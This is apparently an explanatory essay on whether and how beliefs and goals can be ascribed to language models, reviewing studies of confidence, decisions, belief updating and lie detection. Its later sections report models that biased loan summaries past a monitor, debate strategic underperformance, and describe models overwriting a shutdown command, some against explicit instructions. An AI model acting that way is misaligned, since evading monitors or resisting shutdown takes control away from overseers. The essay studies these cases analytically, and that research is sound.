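G is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals we consider, and D is its average probability over all the input-output rules.

Suppose a cleaning robot passes four junctions and can turn left or right at each. The corridors rejoin after every junction, so a wrong turn only delays the robot. The quickest way to its charger is left, right, right, left, and the quickest way to the office is right, left, left, right. We consider these two goals and two devices, one that always turns left and one that always turns right, with a 10% chance of error at each turn.

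The robot goes left, right, right, left. The probability of this sequence is 0.9⁴, or 0.6561, if the robot wants to reach the charger, and 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, if it wants to reach the office, so G is about 0.328. Either device would have had to make two errors, so D is 0.9² × 0.1², or 0.0081. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore about 98%. If it had turned left four times, G and D would be swapped, and the probability would be about 2%.

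Orseau and colleagues compared two descriptions of a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle's next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. Under the agent description, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. When it ran in circles, the device description fit much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path more than 900 times as probable as the device description did. The agent description also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed. A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid them.

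By this definition, a system can be an agent without planning. For example, one part of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo picks a move without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing it as wanting to win takes only a few words. Orseau and colleagues considered the thermostat a borderline case, because a rule for switching the heat on is about as simple as the goal of keeping the room at the right temperature.

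The result also depends on which goals and rules the observer considers and how much weight each gets. If the observer counts every possible program as a device and prefers short programs, however slowly they run, the agent description can outscore the device description by at most a fixed margin, because some of those programs are themselves planners. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalizing slow programs as well as long ones.

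In their experiments, they assumed that the triangle knew where everything was, and inferred only what it wanted. The main study of belief in language models does the reverse, by telling the model its goal and inferring what it believes.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) started from interpretationism and tested whether ascribing beliefs predicts what language models do. They left open whether successful prediction is enough for belief.

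They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a profile of a real patient from an American health survey, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The model saw what one ordinary player had seen, and the question was whether another specific player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read a description of a social-science experiment, and the question was whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B.

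Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts for each case. Three asked how likely the answer was to be yes, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Each prompt included the whole case and an instruction to reason before answering. This produced 24,000 answers per model.

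They then represented the model's degree of belief in each case by a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. Whatever the 16 answers about a patient have in common has to come from z. For a decision, where a = 1 means yes, they assumed that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The numbers α and β describe how the model responds to a particular prompt, and Smolin and Wilder estimated them from the model's answers.

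Suppose α is 1.39 and β is 2 for the prompt about screening. The model then has a 20% chance of recommending screening when z is 0.2, a 50% chance when z is one third, and an 80% chance when z is 0.5. Its decision threshold is one third, where yes and no are equally likely. A larger β makes the change from no to yes more abrupt. If β were 10 and the threshold stayed the same, the model would almost never recommend screening at 0.2 and would almost always recommend it at 0.5.

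Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive. If it were negative, the model would be less likely to screen a patient the more strongly it believed he was ill. Without such a restriction, the test would also be too easy to pass, because a single number can encode any set of answers if we can decode it however we like. They fixed the scale by requiring the model's stated probabilities to equal z on average. Together, these requirements exclude reversed interpretations like the thermostat's.

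### Three prompts with the same threshold

Twelve of the decision prompts belong to matched sets of three. In one set, the prompts about a kidney patient amount to the following:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't.
- Decide whether to screen the patient, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person.

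If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, points on average, so it is worth accepting when p is more than one third. The expected loss is 2p from not screening and 1 − p from screening, so screening is better when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which is also when p is more than one third.

| Probability of disease | Average value of the bet | Average cost of screening | Average cost of not screening | Right answer to all three prompts |
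|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | No |
| 40% | +0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes |

The other sets have thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%, with bets that win 4, 9 and 19 points. In each set, the three prompts are equivalent only for someone who cares about the average result. A cautious person might turn down the bet at 40% and still want the patient screened.

### What the hidden number predicts

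Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from about four-fifths of the cases. In the rest, they worked out z from the model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the answers about likelihood from the decisions. They compared pairs of cases in which the model had answered differently, and scored the predictions by the share of pairs they put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

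The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. As z rose, the most capable models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed threshold, while the less capable ones became only slightly and unreliably more likely to answer yes. Smolin and Wilder discarded any case in which they couldn't read all 16 of a model's answers. They discarded very few cases for most models but 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf games, so its Werewolf score covers only the games in which it followed the format.

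They also tried a version with two hidden numbers per case and one with more flexible curves. Neither predicted noticeably better.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the equation could predict decisions on prompts unlike those it was fitted to. They replaced the separate α for each prompt with the threshold that its instructions implied. They then fitted the equation to two of the three kinds of prompt, such as bets and stated thresholds, and predicted decisions on the third, in this case prompts about the costs of errors. They also fitted it to two areas and predicted decisions in the third. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the area and the kind of prompt were new, accounting for about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate.

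Smolin and Wilder's equation links belief to action in the same way for decisions about kidney patients and votes in Werewolf. This helps to answer an objection in the spirit of Orseau and colleagues, that a device description that doesn't mention belief, such as a formula based on age and weight, might predict the kidney decisions just as well. Smolin and Wilder didn't score such a formula against their own, but it would be useless for predicting votes in Werewolf.

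The strongest models also had decision thresholds close to the ones in their instructions, however the prompt expressed them. Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder showed in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra followed its instructions most closely, ahead of Qwen3 32B and the small Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording, and these models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. Smolin and Wilder concluded that even these models can be usefully described as having degrees of belief, but that the models don't reliably convert those degrees into probabilities. They did not say whether the reluctance to bet was irrational, since it could be risk aversion.

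For the best models, the answer to one question, which asked for a numerical probability, gave over 90% of the improvement over chance in prediction that all the other available answers gave together. So to find out how likely a strong model thinks it is that a patient has kidney disease, it is usually enough to ask. Weak models' answers were less useful for prediction.

### Different reasoning, different beliefs

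So far, z describes what a model's answers to separate prompts have in common. But each answer came from a different instance of the model, with its own reasoning in its context window. Smolin and Wilder therefore tested whether instances of the same model differ in what they believe about the same case.

The experiment used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases from each area. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the answer was to be yes, then gave a numerical probability five times after each piece. About half of the variance in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For example, after reasoning that focused on a patient's age, the model might put the probability of kidney disease near 20% each time, but near 10% after reasoning that focused on his healthy weight. The other half came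 from differences between answers that followed the same piece of reasoning.

A further experiment tested whether the probabilities that followed one piece of reasoning could predict the decisions that followed another, and the reverse. They usually could to some extent, which suggests that instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs. But predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when the probabilities and decisions followed the same reasoning.

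An observer who has seen many conversations can therefore say roughly what the model believes about a patient. To predict the next answer in a particular conversation, she should also look at what the instance has already written there. The figure of one half comes from only two models, and it shows where the differences between answers came from but not how large they were.

### Goals and longer tasks

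Each of these problems has one unknown yes-or-no fact, and the model makes each decision once. A trip planner has to hold many connected beliefs and act on them for hours, while some turn out to be false. Smolin and Wilder noted that it remains to be tested whether beliefs predict behaviour as well in tasks that involve more than one decision.

Their study also doesn't test goals, because most of the decision prompts tell the model what to aim for. If the model screens a patient after reading that missing a case is a serious error, we learn that it can act on a goal it is given, but not what it would aim for without one. Some models may not adopt the user's goal. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' reported beliefs and decisions found that they tend to revert to their own preferences. An observer who wrongly assumed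 that such a model had adopted the user's goal would ascribe the wrong beliefs to it, as we would if we misjudged whether a warehouse robot wanted its parcel.

### When stated confidence and action disagree

Other researchers have compared models' stated confidence with their actions and have often found a mismatch. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In one conversation, the researchers asked the model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In another, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

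If the stated probability expresses everything the model believes about the patient's condition, the model's decision should give us no further information about whether he is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses the condition in forty of them. Those forty should be no more likely to have it than the other sixty. If they are, the model used information in its decisions that its stated probabilities left out.

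Yamin and colleagues ran GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, which made 16 combinations of model and task, and all 16 failed this test. But the failures varied widely in size. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5% or 6% for the others. The models' decisions generally moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. This was clear in nine combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout's decisions about children with fever clearly broke the pattern.

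We would expect some failures even if a model's statements and decisions came from the same belief. Two imprecise thermometers in one room measure the same temperature, but reading the second still improves our estimate. Similarly, a stated probability and a decision can both be imprecise signs of the same z. Yamin and colleagues also asked for them in separate conversations, so they came from different instances, which may have reasoned differently about the patient. When Smolin and Wilder used the value of z inferred from all 16 answers, the decisions of the strongest models added very little information about the truth.

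Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger mismatches in seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model how likely certain future events were, then gave it $100 and the odds from a forecasting site, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. For example, a model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet on it if the site puts it at 40%, and against it if the site puts it at 75%. No model chose the side that matched its own estimate more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models could do the arithmetic, since they had bet perfectly on a fair coin.

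The odds were new information, so a model might reasonably have moved its estimate towards the market's. That would be a reason to bet less, but not to switch sides. A model that starts at 60% and is then shown market odds of 40% might come down to 50%, and should still bet on the event.

In another experiment, the models could use a search tool they were told was reliable. They generally searched more often when they were less confident of an answer, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for some models. When a user told them an answer was wrong, they sometimes gave up answers they had been confident of and defended ones they had doubted.

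The size of the mismatch depended on how Pal and colleagues measured confidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency between confidence and action, the average was 0.36 when they asked the model to state its confidence, 0.47 when they used the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and 0.61 when they counted how often its answers agreed when they repeated the question. They acknowledged that the model may act on a belief that none of these measures captures. With only one measure, we can't tell whether a model has acted against its belief or the measure has failed to capture that belief. Smolin and Wilder reduced this problem by inferring z from several answers.

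| Study | Models | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra | Judgements of likelihood and yes-or-no decisions about the same case | One inferred number predicts strong models well and weak models poorly |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | Medical diagnosis, with the option to defer | Stated probabilities leave out some information, but not much in the strongest models |
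| Pal and colleagues | Seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bets on future events, use of a search tool, replies to a user's challenge | Actions often conflict with measured confidence |

These results don't contradict one another, since no two of the studies tested the same model on the same cases. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study behaved much as Pal and colleagues' findings would lead us to expect. But the use of newer and stronger models may not fully explain the different results. Pal and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how well a model did a task and how consistently it acted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The tasks also differed, since a patient's profile contains most of the evidence a model needs, while a question about a company's future revenue doesn't. Separating these explanations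 would require testing the newest models on the older bets and challenges.

Recent models can still fail to act on their doubts. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was informative, but that they mostly kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer was high enough to make abstaining the better choice.

### Changing beliefs as evidence arrives

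McCarthy also wanted a machine's beliefs to change in a reasonable way. A model could pass Smolin and Wilder's test without meeting this requirement, because z would predict its decisions just as well even if the model had weighed the evidence badly.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having language models revise their probabilities in light of evidence. Some gave results close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often worked better on the task. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, since exact calculation from wrong assumptions gives wrong answers.

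Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a certain symptom is three times as common among them as among healthy people. A model that believes the symptom is 20 times as common should, by Bayes' rule, raise its probability that a patient with the symptom has the disease to 69%. The correct figure is 25%. A cruder model with the same false belief that raised its probability only to 30% would violate Bayes' rule but be much closer to the truth. Deviation from Bayes' rule is therefore evidence that a model's beliefs are inconsistent, but not that ascribing them is useless for prediction.

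Larger models seem to be better at updating beliefs, as they are at acting on them. *BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) reports on seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at inferring hidden facts from accumulating evidence, but they did not reliably use those facts to make better predictions.

It also matters whether the probabilities come from one conversation or several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from different conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Stronger models mostly obeyed these rules within a single conversation. We would expect this if instances of a model partly differ in their beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder found.

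The evidence on longer tasks is mixed. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models made a series of choices, receiving new data between them, and their choices agreed well with their stated beliefs. But in the incomplete-information games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' belief updates started fairly close to Bayes' rule and moved further from it in later rounds.

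## What can go wrong when beliefs are ascribed to language models?

Anyone who ascribes a belief has to say what holds it. For a cash machine, it rarely matters whether we ascribe the belief to the machine or to the bank's whole system. But one set of language model weights can produce thousands of conversations at once, and the model may write as a different character in each. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the term "individuation problem" for the question of which processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They point out that even someone who regards a language model's beliefs as a useful fiction has to answer this question.

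### Weights, hardware and conversations

The simplest candidate is the model itself, meaning its weights and the rules for computing with them. The philosopher David Chalmers considered it in "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejected it because a model in this sense doesn't change during a conversation, behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character, and is an abstract function that might never be run.

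In "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree about the last point. They approach the question as interpretationists, who, like Dennett, tie belief to successful prediction. They therefore look for something whose behaviour fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely.

This counts against ascribing a complete set of beliefs and desires to the weights, but not against ascribing particular beliefs to them. If a model's output places Paris in France in nearly every conversation, its answers on that subject are predictable whatever else is in its context window. McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so he could ascribe this belief to the model as a whole, and beliefs about a customer's deposit only to the instance with information about the deposit in its context window.

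Another candidate for the believer is the hardware, which is where we would look for a thermostat's beliefs. But a company may process a customer's first message on a computer in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and each computer may be handling other people's conversations too. If the computers were the believers, the customer would be talking to a different one with each message.

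That leaves the instance, which doesn't depend on where the hardware is. But Chalmers points out that some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example to a slower model that reasons at length about a hard question. If instances are the believers, the customer has talked to two of them. Chalmers prefers to say that he has talked to one "thread", a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the last. The switch makes little difference to a customer who mentioned his deposit at the start, because the second model reads the same transcript, but it could matter if the first model had worked something out and not written it down.

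The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a conversation with a language model lasts long enough to hold beliefs. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of text generation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also keeps the results of its earlier computations and uses them at each step. Llama 3 70B, for example, can draw on each earlier piece of text through 8 connections in each of its 80 layers, and each connection carries 128 numbers. Once it has processed 100 pieces, it has 64,000 such connections available for the next one.

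Birch could answer that the same model could recompute all these numbers from the transcript, so they contain nothing new. But a different model would compute different numbers, which is why Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread. To predict what a chatbot will do, we only need to know that a deposit mentioned in the first message can affect the answer to the tenth, whether or not this amounts to psychological continuity.

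### Playing a role

Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023) that a chatbot is best described as playing characters. A chatbot trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might say that France are the champions. Shanahan and his colleagues would describe it as playing someone helpful and truthful, who believes what a well-informed person believed when the training data ended. They would not say that the chatbot itself literally believes France are the champions.

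They also described a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers every question consistently, and finally names one. But if the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. It had not chosen an object beforehand, so there was no fact about which one it had in mind. A model that first writes its choice in its reasoning, and keeps that text in its context window, does not have this problem.

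Even if we describe a chatbot as playing a role, we can still ascribe beliefs to the character it plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user talking to an AI assistant is talking to something roughly like a character in a story that the model generates. The paper recommends reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms.

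Others deny that characters have beliefs. Keeling and Street (2026) call this view illusionism in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* and cite Birch as a defender. Illusionists hold that the character is only a projection in the user's mind.

Beckmann and Butlin call these characters personas and think that experiments make them harder to dismiss. A model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave like a broadly "evil" character on unrelated subjects. Researchers have also found patterns in models' internal activity that correlate with particular character traits. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider two candidates besides the instance: a persona within one instance, and a persona that many instances of a model share.

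### A customer rehearses a phone call

Suppose a customer tells his bank's chatbot that his balance was £40 before he paid in £200 this morning. He is nervous about ringing the branch, so he asks the chatbot to play a clerk who hasn't heard about the deposit. When he asks the clerk for his balance, the chatbot answers, "£40."

| Candidate | Belief about the customer's money | What the belief helps us predict |
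|---|---|---|
| The weights | None | Nothing, since other conversations with the same weights don't mention him |
| The instance | He should have £240 | What the chatbot will say if he ends the rehearsal and asks for the real figure |
| The clerk | He has £40 | What the chatbot will write next if he asks the clerk for £50 |
| The Assistant, as a persona shared by many instances | None about him, though it may believe that deposits can take a day to clear | How the chatbot will answer any customer's general questions |

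These ascriptions conflict only if we don't say what we are ascribing the belief to. Someone who hears that "the chatbot thinks he has £40" will wrongly expect the chatbot to repeat that figure after the rehearsal. McCarthy drew a similar distinction in his reply to Searle, when he ascribed understanding of Chinese to the process the man in the room carries out, not to the man.

We could also avoid ascribing beliefs to the clerk at all. If the instance believes that the clerk thinks the balance is £40, and its goal is to play him well, we can predict both the clerk's lines and what happens when the rehearsal ends. McCarthy's preference for economy favours this description when a role is brief. That preference doesn't help us choose between ascribing beliefs to the instance and ascribing them to the Assistant in an ordinary conversation, where the chatbot never steps out of the Assistant role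 and both ascriptions lead to the same predictions.

Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single answer that is right for every purpose. Someone asking who is responsible for an action, or whether an AI system can be harmed, may need to count believers differently from someone predicting what a chatbot will say next. For prediction, the best reply to the individuation problem is to name the candidate believer and check how far beliefs ascribed to it carry over from one conversation to another, as Smolin and Wilder did for models and instances.

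### Looking for beliefs inside a model

The table covers only what the chatbot will say. Some researchers also want to find the belief inside the model, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives practical reasons for doing so. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but nobody can pay a language model, and payment might not affect its answers even if they could. But researchers can read and change every number in the model, and they don't have that kind of access to a brain.

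The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to tell whether a model represents a sentence as true, using the numbers the model computes while reading it. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none of their sentences contained negations. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

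The probes had detected a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth. Many properties correlate with truth in this way. For example, most sentences that researchers can confidently label true are also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. Checking for consistency doesn't rule out these properties either, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent.

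A better test is to change the supposed belief and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Suppose a model is asked whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. If researchers alter its internal numbers so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and it then recommends the newspaper, they have evidence that it was using the belief. Researchers have run similar tests with simple true-or-false questions, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* notes that nobody has comprehensive tests for use across many tasks.

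According to the paper, ascribing beliefs to a language model would be much less helpful if no representation in the model met the paper's standards. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are more permissive. They follow Dennett and hold that an explicit representation is perhaps sufficient for belief, but not necessary. Their example is a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can prepare for these moves even if nothing in the program represents them and each one results from a separate search.

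"Perhaps" is the right word, because a representation can have no effect. The trip planner stored "The museum is closed on Mondays" but never used the sentence. The two positions are closer once we require that the model use the representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* also accepts that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation, and recommends looking for one mainly because language models' behaviour provides so little evidence. That reason was stronger in 2024, when the paper could say that such models did no long-term planning, than it is for models that use tools and carry out tasks. It is weaker still if one number inferred from a model's answers predicts its decisions as well as Smolin and Wilder found.

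### When is a false statement a lie?

The case for looking inside a model is strongest when it might be lying, because its answers are then the evidence we can least trust. A program designed to detect deception has to be tested on examples correctly labelled as honest or deceptive, and Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have such examples.

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that his deposit has cleared when it hasn't. The chatbot may be mistaken, like the airline's program that offered seats on a full flight. To call the statement a lie, we have to ascribe to the chatbot the belief that the deposit hasn't cleared. To call it strategic deception, as Smith and colleagues use the term, we also have to ascribe the goal of making the customer believe something false in order to achieve something. We can't rely on a lie detector for these ascriptions,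 because we need them to find out whether the detector works.

We can usually guess an animal's goal. If a dog wants food, for example, we can infer where it believes the food is from where it looks. With a language model, we may be unsure of both the goal and the belief. If the model only converses, we also can't compare what it says with what it does, as we can with a person.

Behaviour that misleads people may not involve any belief about them. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining the same way when the owner clearly doubts it, the simpler explanation, that it learned whining works, looks better.

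In their example of the same problem in AI, a model was trained to summarize loan applications, and another instance of it used the summaries to make decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. We can't tell from the summaries alone whether it planned to get the bias past the monitor or only acquired a habit of describing some people harshly.

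Role-play also makes it harder to tell what a model believes. MASK, a widely used test of honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility that has been breached. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described the agent snapping to attention and the adrenaline in his veins, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would likely write prompts like those in MASK, it very often said an AI safety researcher or an engineer. This suggests that it took the scene for fiction, though the question itself may have prompted that suspicion.

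A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. If Gemini then says "I am Qwen", it contradicts what it says in other conversations, so a researcher might label the statement a lie. But it was hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, even by telling it to stop role-playing. The same instruction almost always made it stop role-playing after a MASK prompt. Smith and colleagues concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, so the statement was false but honest.

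They thought Gemini was doing more than obeying its instructions, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. This isn't decisive, because an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end, so an obedient model might respond differently to the two instructions without believing either.

It is still possible to identify a lie. If a model isn't trying to mislead us, we can often find out what it believes by asking in several ways and checking that the answers agree. If it might be trying to mislead us, we can change one feature of the situation at a time, such as who will read the answer, and see how the model responds. Current models also tend to write out complicated plans in their reasoning, although a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that a model doesn't put into words. It is most helpful to study beliefs that affect more than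 what the model says about them. Researchers have trained models to believe that the user is of a particular gender and not to reveal this belief, but it still showed in the models' other answers. Smith and colleagues think that these methods are useful but that none is enough by itself.

### Names that promise too much

If researchers often can't tell a lie from a habit or a performance, they should be careful about calling something a lie. Drew McDermott complained about flattering names in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), a complaint Shoham took seriously. A programmer who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that the program understood anything. He thought the General Problem Solver, a well-known early program, would have caused less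 needless excitement if it had been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a similar complaint about research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised the animals almost as their own children collected such anecdotes without asking how often a fitting combination of signs would occur by chance.

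The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for similar results from his chimpanzee, Nim. But when he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and only asked for an orange. A simpler explanation was that he made signs more or less at random until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdote, weak controls and vague theory in research on scheming by AI models. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers when right ones might provide dangerous information, then reported that it "strategically" underperformed, which could be described more plainly as following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out scheming, and they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

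Anthropomorphic language is common in computer science papers. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed the abstracts of 158,847 papers from 2023 and 2024. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if a language model assigned a higher probability to "he" or "she" than to "it" in at least one sentence about a system. The share rose from 34% to 40% over the two years, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers about large language models. These figures show how researchers write, but not how often their descriptions were wrong. For example, a sentence saying that a model answered a question may count as anthropomorphic, even though it may be the clearest way to describe what happened.

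Ibrahim and Cheng's more specific criticism is that the word researchers choose can determine which explanations they consider. If researchers call a false statement deception, they may look for an intention to deceive and treat it as a trait of the whole model, when it belongs to one instance in one context. Describing the statement as role-play would also lead them to examine the training text the role came from. Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to ban human terms, and recommend using both kinds of description.

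Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in "Going Whole Hog" (2025). They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and argue that these are literally true. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Something that answers questions knows things, and something that knows things has beliefs.
3. Something that makes suggestions acts, and something that acts has intentions and desires.
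4. Therefore ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions.

They reject the objection that a language model is "just" predicting the next word, much as List rejects the objection that a machine only runs a program. They also don't think a model's mistakes count against its having a mind, since people make mistakes too. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

Cappelen and Dever contrast modern chatbots with ELIZA, the program that rearranged its users' sentences. They say the impression that ELIZA is really talking fades quickly, while the impression that a modern chatbot is talking does not. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that greater consistency might only strengthen the same illusion. The second objection is a good one if fluent conversation is the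 only evidence, but it is weaker when an ascribed belief correctly predicts decisions that the observer hasn't yet seen.

Cappelen and Dever's argument is weaker where it moves from one mental quality to the others. In the rehearsal, the chatbot answered the customer's question with "£40", but the instance did not believe that the customer had £40. A cash machine also answers a question when it prints a balance, and McCarthy would have ascribed a belief about the balance to it without ascribing all the other mental qualities that usually go with a person's answer. He ascribed such qualities separately, so each needs its own evidence, which was also the aim of McDermott's advice.

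### Why a model avoided being shut down

Changing a model's situation can provide evidence about its goal. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models worked through maths problems and were due to shut down partway. Some of them overwrote the shutdown command. They may have wanted to keep running, or they may have wanted to finish the problems and the shutdown was in the way.

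Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda compared these explanations in a 2025 investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Smith and colleagues cite as a worked example. In its reasoning, the model treated the problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle. This favoured the second explanation, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore changed the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. Gemini stopped interfering, and so did two OpenAI models. If the models had interfered mainly to keep running, the new instructions would have given them no obvious reason to stop.

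The two explanations could be tested against each other because they predicted different responses to the new instructions. Avoiding mental terms would not have helped anyone choose between them, since both ascribe beliefs and goals. The result also doesn't cover every model. Palisade Research, which designed the original experiment, later reported that some models, including Grok 4, interfered with shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to. These models may still have been putting the task first. To find out, an experimenter could let them finish every problem before shutting them down. This would remove a model's reason to interfere if it only wanted to finish, but not if it wanted to keep running.
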